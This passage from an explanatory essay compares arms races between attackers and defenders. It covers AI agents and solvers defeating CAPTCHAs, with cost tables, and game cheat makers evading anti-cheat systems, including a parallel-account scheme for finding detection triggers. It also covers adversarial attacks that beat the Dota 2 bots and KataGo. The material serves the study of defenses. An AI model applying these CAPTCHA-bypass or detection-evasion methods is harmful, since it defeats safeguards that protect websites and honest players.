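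Websites could not simply make the tests harder, because real users give up. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 people who started a task with CAPTCHAs abandoned it. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of a university's account service for 13 months and concluded that websites should stop using this version of reCAPTCHA.

### When a correct answer is not enough

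Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, trained a small image-recognition model on about 14,000 labeled pictures of the 13 kinds of object reCAPTCHA asked about. They report solving 100% of the CAPTCHAs. reCAPTCHA can serve one challenge after another, and they counted a run as solved once Google let the program through, even if some of its answers were wrong. The 70.78% from 2016 is a share of individual challenges, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

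The number of challenges the program faced depended heavily on factors other than its answers. Using a single internet address, it passed 20 times and then got stuck, and the researchers stopped after almost 200 challenges in a row. With a new address for each run, it passed all 100 times but needed an average of 19.2 challenges. Moving the mouse pointer along a curve reduced the average to 8.4, and adding a real user's cookies and browsing history reduced it to 2.7. A person working under the same conditions averaged 3.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

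The number of challenges also gives an attacker more information than pass or fail. Google does not reveal its risk score, but an attacker who gets fewer challenges after a change can infer that the change helped.

Sites now rely heavily on such signals. reCAPTCHA v3 runs in the background and gives each visitor a score from 0.0 (suspicious) to 1.0 (probably human), and each site decides what score to require. Some sites also limit sign-ups from one address or ask for a code sent by text message. Google was already asking for a code in 2010 after several sign-ups from one address, and Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts had then become hard to buy at any price.

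Picture tests are still a fallback for visitors with low scores, and free software can now pass them. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used two openly available models on an ordinary laptop, without any training on CAPTCHAs. Their program passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, with a median of three challenges and 57 seconds per successful session. The models got only 58% of the tests with nine separate pictures exactly right, and 43.5% of those that divide one photograph into 16 squares, but the program could try up to 20 challenges per session, and Google seems to accept answers that are slightly off.

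Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failed sessions to Google's continuing suspicion, but their data suggest that recognition also mattered. The program passed 99.5% of sessions with only separate pictures, and 86–88% of those where at least half the challenges used the divided photograph. All sessions started from a fresh browser with no history, so the experiment did not test the program with a trusted profile.

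### General-purpose agents

Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, can attempt CAPTCHAs without a specialized solver. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them as browser agents on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3%, far more than the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. The benchmarks use different puzzles, so the figures do not measure a year's progress exactly, but the best models had clearly improved. Results still varied widely by type. GPT-5.4 solved every distorted-text puzzle but only 25% of those that required clicking icons in order.

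Success rates fell when the benchmark also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fit a plausible way of solving the puzzle. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng et al., 2026) examined this problem with newer models. GPT-5.5, working through an existing agent program, passed two-thirds of 90 tasks. On 13 others, it gave the correct answer but the checker rejected it. The model passed seven of those 13 with a new control program that limited it to actions its tools supported and used feedback to guide retries.

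In a separate test, giving that program unlimited retries raised its success rate only from 82.2% to 83.6% and nearly quadrupled the time per task. These checks are simpler than a real website's, which may also use a visitor's history or device. Newer models probably do better on the puzzles, but their movements would not necessarily look human.

### What 100,000 solves cost

Published prices allow a rough comparison of people and programs in dollars per success, and the same measure works for jailbreaks. Where a source gives the cost per attempt, the table divides that cost by the success rate.

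| Solver | Published cost | Cost of 100,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human services, 2010 | $1–$20 per 1,000 solved | $100–$2,000 |
| Human service for picture tests, 2016 | $2 per 1,000 solved | $200 |
| Halligan, an agent using GPT-4o, 2025 | $0.024 per attempt, 60.7% success | about $4,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, separate pictures, 2026 | $0.150 per attempt, 95.5% success | about $15,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, divided photograph, 2026 | $0.268 per attempt, 50.5% success | about $53,100 |
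| Free models on a laptop, 2026 | Electricity | about $17 |

The figures for Halligan, Claude and the free models come from Sivakorn and Gottlieb, except for the electricity estimate. At the pace of their live test, one laptop would take about 120 days to complete 100,000 successful sessions. The estimate assumes that the laptop draws 30 watts throughout and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other rows count single challenges. A live session often contains several, so the free models' advantage is larger than the table shows. The human prices are old and may have changed. In 2010, a service using human workers solved 15 CAPTCHAs per second, fast enough to finish 100,000 in under two hours.

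At these prices, the most capable models are the least economical replacement for human solvers. Halligan costs about 20 times as much per success as the 2016 human service, and Claude about 80 to 265 times as much. This makes *m* larger than *h* in the formula above, so the program doesn't pay for itself however many CAPTCHAs it solves. The free models are less accurate per challenge but can retry at almost no cost.

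Even a free model has to be set up. Human solvers would charge $200 for 100,000 CAPTCHAs, so a program that costs $17 to run saves money only if setting it up costs less than $183. An attacker who had to hire a programmer for a week would do better to pay human solvers. For 10 million CAPTCHAs, human solvers would charge $20,000, and the same week of programming is probably worthwhile. Programs therefore replace human solvers on large jobs first, and on smaller ones as setup gets cheaper. Sivakorn and Gottlieb had an AI coding assistant write their program, which suggests that setup is already much cheaper than the $10,000 Motoyama and colleagues assumed.

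Programs also stay useful for longer than they did in 2010. A solver built for one style of distorted text stopped working when the site changed the style, but the free models accept any object name, so they still work when a site asks for tractors instead of buses. Salman and Bicakci's *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a solver that uses a large model's answers to update a smaller detector as it encounters new tests. None of these studies measured how many commercial attackers have switched from people to programs.

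The table also omits the cost of the IP addresses an attacker needs to look trustworthy. If Google blocked each address after 20 passes, as it did in Plesner and colleagues' single run without address changes, 100,000 passes would take 5,000 addresses. An attacker who hires people to solve the pictures may need those addresses too, because the attacker's own browser still connects to the site.

Commercial attackers used the solving services, while academic or independent researchers built most of the programs in these studies. Plesner and colleagues also found several free solvers that individuals had posted online, one with a reported success rate of 23–32%, but they could not get the code to run. Someone who wants a single account can solve the CAPTCHA by hand. Creating a thousand accounts no longer requires knowing how to program, since Sivakorn and Gottlieb also got Claude to solve the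 tests from written instructions alone. Claude was often too slow for live sessions, which expire after two minutes, and a thousand successes would cost between about $160 and $530, compared with $2 for the human service.

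## Cheat makers and anti-cheat systems in online games

In an online game, part of the system under attack runs on the attacker's own machine. A player's PC needs information such as opponents' positions to draw the game, and a cheat program can read it from the PC's memory. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Anti-Cheat* that two types of cheat dominate online shooters. "Extra-sensory perception" cheats display hidden information, such as enemies behind a wall, and aimbots aim the player's weapon. Both give the cheater an advantage over human opponents, unlike the exploits that players have found against game-playing AIs.

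Unlike a purchased CAPTCHA answer, which works once, a cheat can work for every player. All players run the same game code, so only one person has to write the cheat, as *GAN-Aimbots* (2022) explains.

### Hobbyists, sellers and customers

Hobbyists share findings, cheats and expertise on public forums. *Playing by Unwritten Rules*, a thesis from Royal Holloway, University of London, examines two of these forums, MPGH and UnknownCheats, which hold over 7 million posts. Collins and colleagues relied on such forums to learn how anti-cheat systems work, because members discuss the systems in great detail. Some members are very skilled. Those who take part for interest or status are amateurs, but a forum doesn't show who also sells cheats.

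Cheat sellers are professionals. Collins and colleagues surveyed 80 websites that sold cheats by subscription, for about $10 to $240 a month. To estimate sales, they multiplied each site's traffic by the share of visitors who typically buy something from an online shop, 0.7% to 4%. This gave 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and a combined revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The estimate may be low, because payment records from a lawsuit showed that one site sold 5,848 cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months, and the same method would have predicted at most 3,699. China and South Korea have laws against cheat software, but few other countries do. Publishers elsewhere have sued sellers over copyright, with mixed results.

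Customers need no technical skill, and by using a cheat they also test it. When a publisher bans them, the cheat's developer can infer that the current version is no longer safe. Most cheat sites have a status page that shows whether each cheat works and whether anti-cheat systems detect it, so one customer's ban can lead to a warning for the rest. The developer can learn from many customers' trials at once, while any customer who is banned loses the account and everything earned on it.

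AI coding agents may be weakening this division of labor. Phillip Koskinas works on Vanguard, the anti-cheat system of Riot Games, which publishes *Valorant* and *League of Legends*. In his June 2026 article *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, he writes that anyone with a subscription to a coding agent can now make a cheat. Riot was finding more distinct cheats than ever, many of them used by only one person. Such cheats give their makers very little feedback, and Koskinas claims that Vanguard needs little effort to ban the people who make them.

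### How anti-cheat systems find cheats

The simplest detection method compares files and programs on the player's PC with signatures, which are patterns taken from known cheats. It works only after the anti-cheat company has a copy of the cheat, and the cheat's developer can often evade it by changing the code. Cheats shared in small private groups take longer to find, and some jailbreakers share their jailbreaks this way too.

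Other checks inspect the operating system. Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, with limited rights. Its core and many device drivers run in kernel mode, where they can read and change almost anything. A cheat in the kernel can falsify the data that an anti-cheat program in user mode receives, so many anti-cheat systems now install a kernel driver too. Windows normally blocks unsigned drivers, but cheat developers exploit security flaws in signed ones, and anti-cheat systems block drivers with known flaws. The anti-cheat system Vanguard starts when the computer boots, because a cheat that loaded first could hide from software that started later.

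In *Watching the Watchers*, Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) found that multiple anti-cheat systems blocked several flawed drivers that criminals had used to install malware. They concluded that cheat makers and anti-cheat companies move faster than malware authors and the security products designed to stop them.

They also describe a defense that limits how well a cheat transfers from one player to another. A cheat developer has to find where in memory the game keeps each value, and normally does this once for all customers. If the publisher gives every player a slightly different copy of the game and keeps changing the copies, the developer has to adapt the cheat to each one or write a cheat that locates the values itself. Graham wanted a separate spam filter for every user for much the same reason.

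Anti-cheat systems can also judge how someone plays. In February 2026, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* announced checks on the timing and consistency of players' inputs. These checks target hardware devices that correct a player's aim, whose settings vary too much for a single signature to catch. Models that judge play need examples of cheating, and Riot had none before it released *Valorant* on consoles, so its employees cheated in internal test matches, according to Chavez's *Vanguard x VALORANT*. Real cheaters began adapting during the launch weekend.

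### VACnet

In a 2018 talk, Valve programmer John McDonald described VACnet, the company's learned cheat detector for *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. According to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, VACnet records how a player's view moves from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after it, along with details such as the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit. It takes 140 shots from a window of eight rounds and estimates the likelihood that human reviewers would convict the player. Valve started with aimbots because they have to act when the player shoots, and subtler cheats remained difficult to detect.

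The human reviewers were players who watched recordings of suspects in a system called Overwatch. They convicted in 15–30% of cases reported by other players and 80–95% of cases reported by VACnet. VACnet was also trained on their verdicts, so it could learn to detect a new kind of cheating once reviewers recognized it. After retraining, the conviction rate could approach 100% until cheaters adapted. It stayed at 99% for a while after Valve quietly extended VACnet to two-on-two matches. McDonald (2018) adds in the talk's summary that retraining let VACnet detect new cheating behavior within hours, and that certain types of cheats became a hundred times rarer.

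A conviction rate measures how often reviewers agreed with an accusation, not how many cheaters VACnet missed, so a model can achieve a high rate by reporting only blatant cases. Cheat developers can also adapt to this kind of model. Collins and colleagues report that aimbots that imitate how a person aims have largely replaced ones that snap instantly to a target.

Judging every player in the game's roughly 600,000 daily matches took four minutes of processor time per match, or 2.4 million minutes a day. That kept about 1,700 processors busy around the clock, and Valve bought twice as many to leave room for growth. Most other learned detectors have less evidence behind them. *XGuardian* (2026) notes that researchers have tested most earlier ones only on small, simulated datasets.

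### Prices and downtime as measures of defense

Collins and colleagues also examined whether stronger anti-cheat software makes cheating harder in practice. They ran 14 tests on 11 popular shooters. Each test imitated a building block of a cheat, such as changing a game file or injecting code into the running game. Using only these tests, they ranked the games by which actions their defenses prevented or detected and how severely they punished them. They then compared the ranking with the average price of each game's cheats on 21 websites, and with how often the cheats worked over 37 days, according to the status pages of nine websites.

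| Game | Rank (1.1 is strongest) | Where the anti-cheat runs | Cheats tracked | Average share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1.1 | Kernel, from startup | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | 1.2 | Kernel | 29 | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 2.1 | Kernel | 9 | 87.7% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 2.2 | Kernel | 16 | 83.3% |
| The Finals | 2.3 | Kernel | 17 | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | 2.4 | User mode | 10 | 73.8% |
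| Apex Legends | 2.5 | Kernel | 25 | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 2.6 | Kernel | 15 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 3.1 | User mode | 11 | 86.2% |
| Team Fortress 2 | 3.1 | User mode | 1 | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | 3.2 | User mode | 3 | 98% |

Games with stronger defenses had more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), and those cheats worked for less time (a correlation of −0.765). A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats. Collins and colleagues conclude that strong defenses make cheating more expensive and less reliable but do not eliminate it.

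The evidence from prices is more convincing than the evidence from downtime, which depends mostly on the games at the two ends of the ranking. Among the six games in the middle, Battlefield 2042 had the strongest defenses and Warzone the weakest, yet cheats worked more often for Battlefield 2042. The averages also hide the fact that every game except Rainbow Six Siege had at least one cheat that worked for the whole period. Sellers wrote the status pages themselves. The tests left out server-side models and signatures of known cheats, which may have put Counter-Strike 2 at a disadvantage.

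The status pages also give an idea of how quickly cheat developers iterate. Half of the tracked cheats for The Finals went down within a day of one game update. After another update a few days later, five went offline and returned after two to seven days.

### What the companies report

Publishers' recent figures come from their own data, and outsiders cannot check them. Koskinas put the share of ranked PC matches with a cheater at about 0.7% for Riot's two games in June 2026. Koskinas's earlier article, *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, reports that the median cheater in *Valorant* completed six games in 2024 before a ban. It also reports that when Riot stopped releasing updates over the holidays, cheating rose in several regions and briefly reached 10% of ranked matches in Brazil. The global share fell below 1% after Riot began shipping new detections again. School holidays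 may have contributed, but the timing suggests that Vanguard's results depend heavily on frequent updates.

Activision uses the Ricochet anti-cheat system in its *Call of Duty* games. In its March 2025 *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update*, the company reported over 228,000 bans since the release of *Black Ops 6*, with 23% of cheaters removed before their first match. In a statement reproduced in GamingTrend's *Black Ops 7 beta has impressive anti-cheat results*, Activision said that nearly 99% of matches in the 2025 beta were free of cheaters and that the median detection took three matches. That median can include only the cheaters Ricochet caught.

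*Battlefield 6* is protected by Javelin, EA's anti-cheat system. EA publishes the game's "match infection rate", the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. The rate includes both suspected and confirmed cheaters, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) update for January. It was about 2% in the week after the game's launch in October 2025, EA announced at the time.

EA's May update, also titled *Battlefield 6* (2026), shows how quickly cheat developers can respond. The rate had reached 5.61% on May 11. The next day, EA launched a ranked mode and switched on several detections it had held back for the launch. By May 19 the rate had fallen to 3.14%, but most cheat developers were then switching to a way of faking a security chip that the game requires. By the end of the month the rate was back above 5%. EA had already known about this method but tolerated it because some honest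 players had faulty motherboards that could not pass the check. The cheat developers therefore recovered by adopting a known method, which takes less time than finding a new one.

In June the rate rose to 6.59%, although sellers were reporting failures, detections or downtime for 107 of the 112 cheat products and groups that EA tracked. Evidently, people don't necessarily stop cheating when sellers report problems. In August, EA found that part of the increase was an error caused by players reporting highly skilled but honest opponents. EA changed the definition, which makes the long rise hard to interpret. Mistaken reports are less likely to explain the sharp fall in May.

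The percentages also depend on match size. If one player in 1,000 cheats, about 1% of 10-player matches contain a cheater, but about 6% of 64-player matches do. *Battlefield* matches can be much larger than *Valorant*'s five against five, so EA's higher rate does not show that a larger share of its players cheat.

### Why bans come late

Anti-cheat systems often detect a cheater immediately but let the account keep playing. Chavez explains that if bans were instant, a cheat developer could change the cheat, get a new account, see whether Riot banned it, and repeat until they knew what had triggered the ban. Riot therefore delays many bans, and Koskinas mentions a monthly wave of bans against people who use special hardware to read the game's memory. A chatbot that immediately refuses a request gives attackers the quick feedback that Riot tries to withhold.

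Delaying bans can slow a cheat developer's search for what triggers detection. Suppose a cheat has ten features, and exactly one of them triggers detection. With instant bans, the developer can switch on five features and see whether the account survives. Either result halves the number of possible triggers, so repeating the test finds the right one in at most four tries. If bans come in monthly waves, the same four tests take four months.

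The developer doesn't have to run the tests one after another, however. Four accounts can run at the same time, each with a different selection of the ten numbered features:

| Account | Value | Features switched on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8, 9, 10 |
| B | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 |
| D | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |

After the next wave, the developer adds up the values of the banned accounts. If B and C were banned, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6, so feature 6 is the trigger. Every feature produces a different sum, so the developer can find the trigger in one month with four accounts. For 1,000 features, ten accounts would be enough, while testing in sequence could take ten months. Delay therefore slows sequential search much more than parallel search, although parallel search still has to wait for the wave.

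Publishers can make the parallel tests less informative. If each wave banned a random half of the detected accounts, an account's survival would be only weak evidence that it had not been detected. The cheat developer could run five copies of each account, so that all five would escape by luck only about 3% of the time, but this would take 20 accounts. A second trigger would also make the results ambiguous. If features 1 and 2 were both detected, accounts C and D would be banned, just as they would be if only feature 3 were detected.

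Anti-cheat systems can also obstruct parallel search by making accounts harder to replace. Vanguard can ban a PC by a key in its security chip, so a cheater may have to replace the chip or even the processor. In South Korea, players have to register with a national identity number, and Koskinas reports that bans last much longer there. Elsewhere, cheaters can create free accounts or steal existing ones. Chavez says that Riot later reverses 4% of its *Valorant* cheating bans because someone had taken over the account. When a seller has many customers, their use of the cheat also serves as a set of parallel tests, especially if they use different versions or settings.

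Riot delays bans for less time than it could. Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, reports that cheaters in *League of Legends* used to play more than 45 games before a ban and now play fewer than 10, and that most of the remaining delay is deliberate. Neither Koskinas nor Chavez gives data comparing instant with delayed bans, so the best length of delay is probably a matter of judgment.

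### What the delay costs honest players

A cheater who completes six games of *Valorant* meets up to 54 other players, 30 of them as opponents. Riot announced a feature that gives players back the ranking points they lost to a cheater after the cheater is banned, but it doesn't make up for their lost time. Faster bans also have a drawback, because according to Koskinas, cheaters who expect a ban within a few games cheat as blatantly as they can until it arrives.

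Players also faced more cheating because EA saved up detections for the launch of its ranked mode. In the 11 days before the launch, the match infection rate rose from 4.81% to 5.61%. EA gives a separate reason for caution in *Raising the Bar* (2026). It could ban more people faster, but would risk banning honest players.

Some publishers try to protect honest players without waiting for a ban. Activision sometimes sabotages cheaters during a match, for example by making their weapons disappear, and says it disrupted over 55,000 of them this way in August 2025. Cheaters clearly notice, since Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) describes them asking on social media why this happened. The sabotage therefore gives them the quick feedback that delayed bans withhold. A less noticeable method is to match suspected cheaters with each other. Forum members reported that Ricochet did this,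 according to Collins and colleagues. It resembles how Facebook hid phishing messages from their intended victims, since the cheater can keep playing without knowing that anything has changed.

### The dispute over monitoring

Players objected to Vanguard from the start. secret.club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) quotes a widely shared complaint that Vanguard had more power over a computer than the owner's administrator account. According to PC Gamer's *Valorant cheating 'at an all-time low'*, many also disliked that it started when the computer did and kept running when they weren't playing.

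The objections have some technical basis. An error in a kernel driver can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. In their 2025 talk, Collins and colleagues showed that Vanguard disables parts of Windows' protection against changes to its kernel so that it can install traps for cheats there. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) concludes that kernel-level systems are the most effective against several kinds of cheats, but that their effectiveness comes from "rootkit-like privileges", the kind of access that attackers seek for hidden malware.

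Publishers reply that anti-cheat software with less access would not work. Koskinas argues that a program in user mode cannot detect a cheat that controls the operating system underneath it. Riot also says that Vanguard's driver has no network connection of its own and stays off after a failed start so it can't crash the computer repeatedly. These assurances address reliability and some privacy concerns, but players still have to trust a company that deliberately keeps the workings of its software secret.

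The test results of Collins and colleagues partly support the publishers. The two strongest defenses ran in the kernel, but Overwatch 2 ranked above two kernel-level systems without using the kernel. Publishers can also reduce the need for monitoring by sending less information to the player's PC. According to *GAN-Aimbots*, *World of Tanks* does not reveal an enemy's position until the enemy is in view, so there is little for a cheat to read. Koskinas says that a fast shooter cannot hide everything this way, presumably because the PC needs some positions slightly early to draw the game without delay. Hiding positions would not stop an aimbot that only reads the screen.

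Since June 2026, Vanguard hasn't had to start with the computer on PCs that meet certain security requirements. Newer versions of Windows 11 can give Vanguard a tamper-resistant list of all drivers loaded since startup, so it doesn't have to watch them load. About 35% of Riot's players already qualified when the option appeared, and most others could qualify by changing their settings. Javelin already ran only during games. Both systems still use the kernel while someone is playing.

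## Amateur players against superhuman game AIs

Players have sometimes beaten very strong game AIs without cheating, by steering the game into situations the AIs handle badly. OpenAI let the public play its bots for *Dota 2*, a team battle game, and players looked for weaknesses by playing against them. Researchers trained a second program to find a weakness in the Go program KataGo, and people then learned to exploit it by hand.

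### A one-on-one Dota bot

In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot that played one-on-one games of *Dota 2*, which is normally played by two teams of five. The bot had learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play). At The International, the game's annual championship, it beat several top professionals, including one who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable.

OpenAI also set up the bot at an event there, where players tried to beat it by any means possible in over 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the bot's win over a former world champion, already lists three kinds of successful exploit:

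- Players lured the bot's "creeps", computer-controlled soldiers that march toward the enemy base, into chasing them. By doing this repeatedly, they ended up with dozens of creeps running after them, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Players bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They killed it early and used the head start to kill it again.
- Highly skilled players killed the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five hits with one spell in quick succession.

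The first two are recipes that other players could copy. The third required players rated 6,000 to 7,000, in a game where 58% of players were rated below 3,000. OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 games people won or how often each exploit worked. At least one odd strategy, distracting the bot with a courier, failed.

The professional Pajkatt had found another weakness earlier that week by buying a healing item unusually early and baiting the bot into a fight. OpenAI had trained the bot on a few dozen sets of items, and it had never faced this one. OpenAI added the new set to its training within days and expected similar changes to fix the other exploits.

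### Four days of public games

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five bots, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI (2019) then opened it to the public from April 18 to 21 to find out whether it was as exploitable as the earlier bot. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games in this "Arena". The bots won 99.4% of them, and 29 teams won the other 42. The bots' wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before the main game had begun. Excluding those games, human teams won about 1%.

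The first human win came after about 459 games, and only three teams won in the first 1,000 games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning for the event, so a strategy that worked once could work again. One team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports attributes the streak to split-pushing, in which players attack buildings in different parts of the map instead of fighting the other team together. The other 28 winning teams won 32 games in total, so at least 24 of them won only once.

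The winning methods don't seem to have spread among the players. Over the whole event, about four teams per 1,000 games won for the first time. Three did so in the first 1,000 games, which is close to what we would expect if the players had not improved at all. One possible reason is that the strategies took great skill. GamesBeat reported that the 115 players who beat the bots had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. The first team to win was a professional team from Thailand. Another is that the average team played only 2.3 games, so it had little chance to apply what it learned from a loss.

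OpenAI Five may also have had fewer weaknesses than the 2017 bot. Berner and colleagues randomized heroes and items in its training games and had it play a fifth of those games against its older versions. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which left players fewer odd combinations to try. OpenAI retired the bots as competitors after the event, so the public never had longer to look for weaknesses.

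### Training a program to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its last liberty (an empty point next to the group). The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, first developed by David Wu, is a free Go program that many professionals and enthusiasts use to train and to analyze games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can also search before it moves, by simulating how the game might continue. Its amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than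 128 visits it plays better than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained an "adversary", a program designed only to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. They needed what they call gray-box access, meaning the adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the network's parameters or gradients. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access, and the downloaded copy never changes. Players in the Dota Arena, by contrast, could only play ordinary games against the bots.

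The adversary started with a random network and played repeatedly against KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It chose each move by search, using its own network to propose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Because it would have learned very little from losing every game, it first faced an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Once it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a stronger version. When it could beat the strongest network, Wang and colleagues gradually increased KataGo's search, eventually to 131,072 visits.

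The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, using a trick that depends on how computers score Go. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory. When it passed, KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that these stones were dead, but under the computer rules they stopped KataGo from scoring most of its territory. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still cost it the game. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

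The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different attack that also worked against the unpatched version. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 1,048 | 100% |
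| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary was still bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it easily, and it ranked at about beginner level during a month of public play on an online Go server.

### Rings of stones

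The adversary first places a small, dead-looking group of stones in an area KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves for much of this time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

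Wu's explanation is that the network counts some liberties more than once. Suppose every stone passes a running total of liberties to its neighbor. In a line of stones, the total is correct at the end. In a ring with six liberties, the total can go around again and become 12 or 18, so a nearly captured group appears very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they broke a ring by changing the color of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the position was otherwise almost the same.

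### From the program to human players

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. Pelrine built the inner group, got the program to surround it, and closed off the ring before the program defended it. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

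Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the same server. In the remaining game, the capture succeeded, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

The attack also worked on other programs. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. *Human games*, on the project's website, reports that Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero. Leela Zero searched less in those games than in the adversary's, with 4,096 visits instead of up to 40,000, but Pelrine also beat it at 100,000 visits. Pelrine probably did better because a person who understood the general plan could adapt it, while the adversary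 still predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network and was often wrong.

Pelrine was an amateur Go player but also a researcher, so these games don't show an amateur attacker succeeding alone. Other Go enthusiasts are a closer example. After the attack became public, they used it to beat several top programs, including Sai and FineArt. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) links to a video that teaches it. In Dota, the people who found an exploit were also the ones with the skill to use it, whereas in Go the hard part was finding the exploit, and a good player could then learn it from game records.

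### Why Go players had not found it

KataGo had been public since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. Individual players may have seen KataGo misjudge a ring without being able to reproduce the mistake. Large rings are very rare in normal games, so people had little experience with them and KataGo's self-play included few.

An ordinary player trying to find the attack also gets discouraging feedback. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small inner group on move 20 and started to surround the ring around move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. Someone trying this plan would have to play badly for well over 100 moves before seeing any benefit. Anyone who reviewed the game with KataGo would probably see many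 of the necessary moves marked as mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also tested programs that played strangely in simple ways: making random moves, staying near the edge, following a spiral or mirroring the opponent. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against an unpatched KataGo without search, but none of the four worked well once KataGo used even four visits.

The adversary got useful feedback sooner because it began with weak opponents. Early in training, it beat only an early version of KataGo, and a Go expert could not identify a strategy in its play. It then learned to capture large groups that were running out of liberties, which worked against stronger versions that played without search. Later, it mainly targeted ring-shaped groups, and it needed almost as much training again before the attack worked reliably against versions that used search. At the pace of the Dota Arena,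 the public would take about 18 months to play as many games as the adversary did. People can learn more from each game, but they would also need a reason to keep trying such an unpromising plan.

Players also have little reason to look for weaknesses that don't help them in normal games. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the passing trick survived for years because it did not work under human rules. If people could have won with it, someone might have found it much sooner, and Wu could have fixed it.

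### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, which he had picked by hand from the adversary's games. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still captured rings but built them slightly differently.

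The repair did increase the computation the attack needed. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated from the trend in their results that a win rate above 90% would take about 10,000 days on one graphics processor. Against the original KataGo, the attack reached 94% with about 1,200 days.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to beat each new attack. For the second, they changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which passes information between neighboring points layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large groups. The team therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

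| Defense | New attack | Visits used by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from more positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
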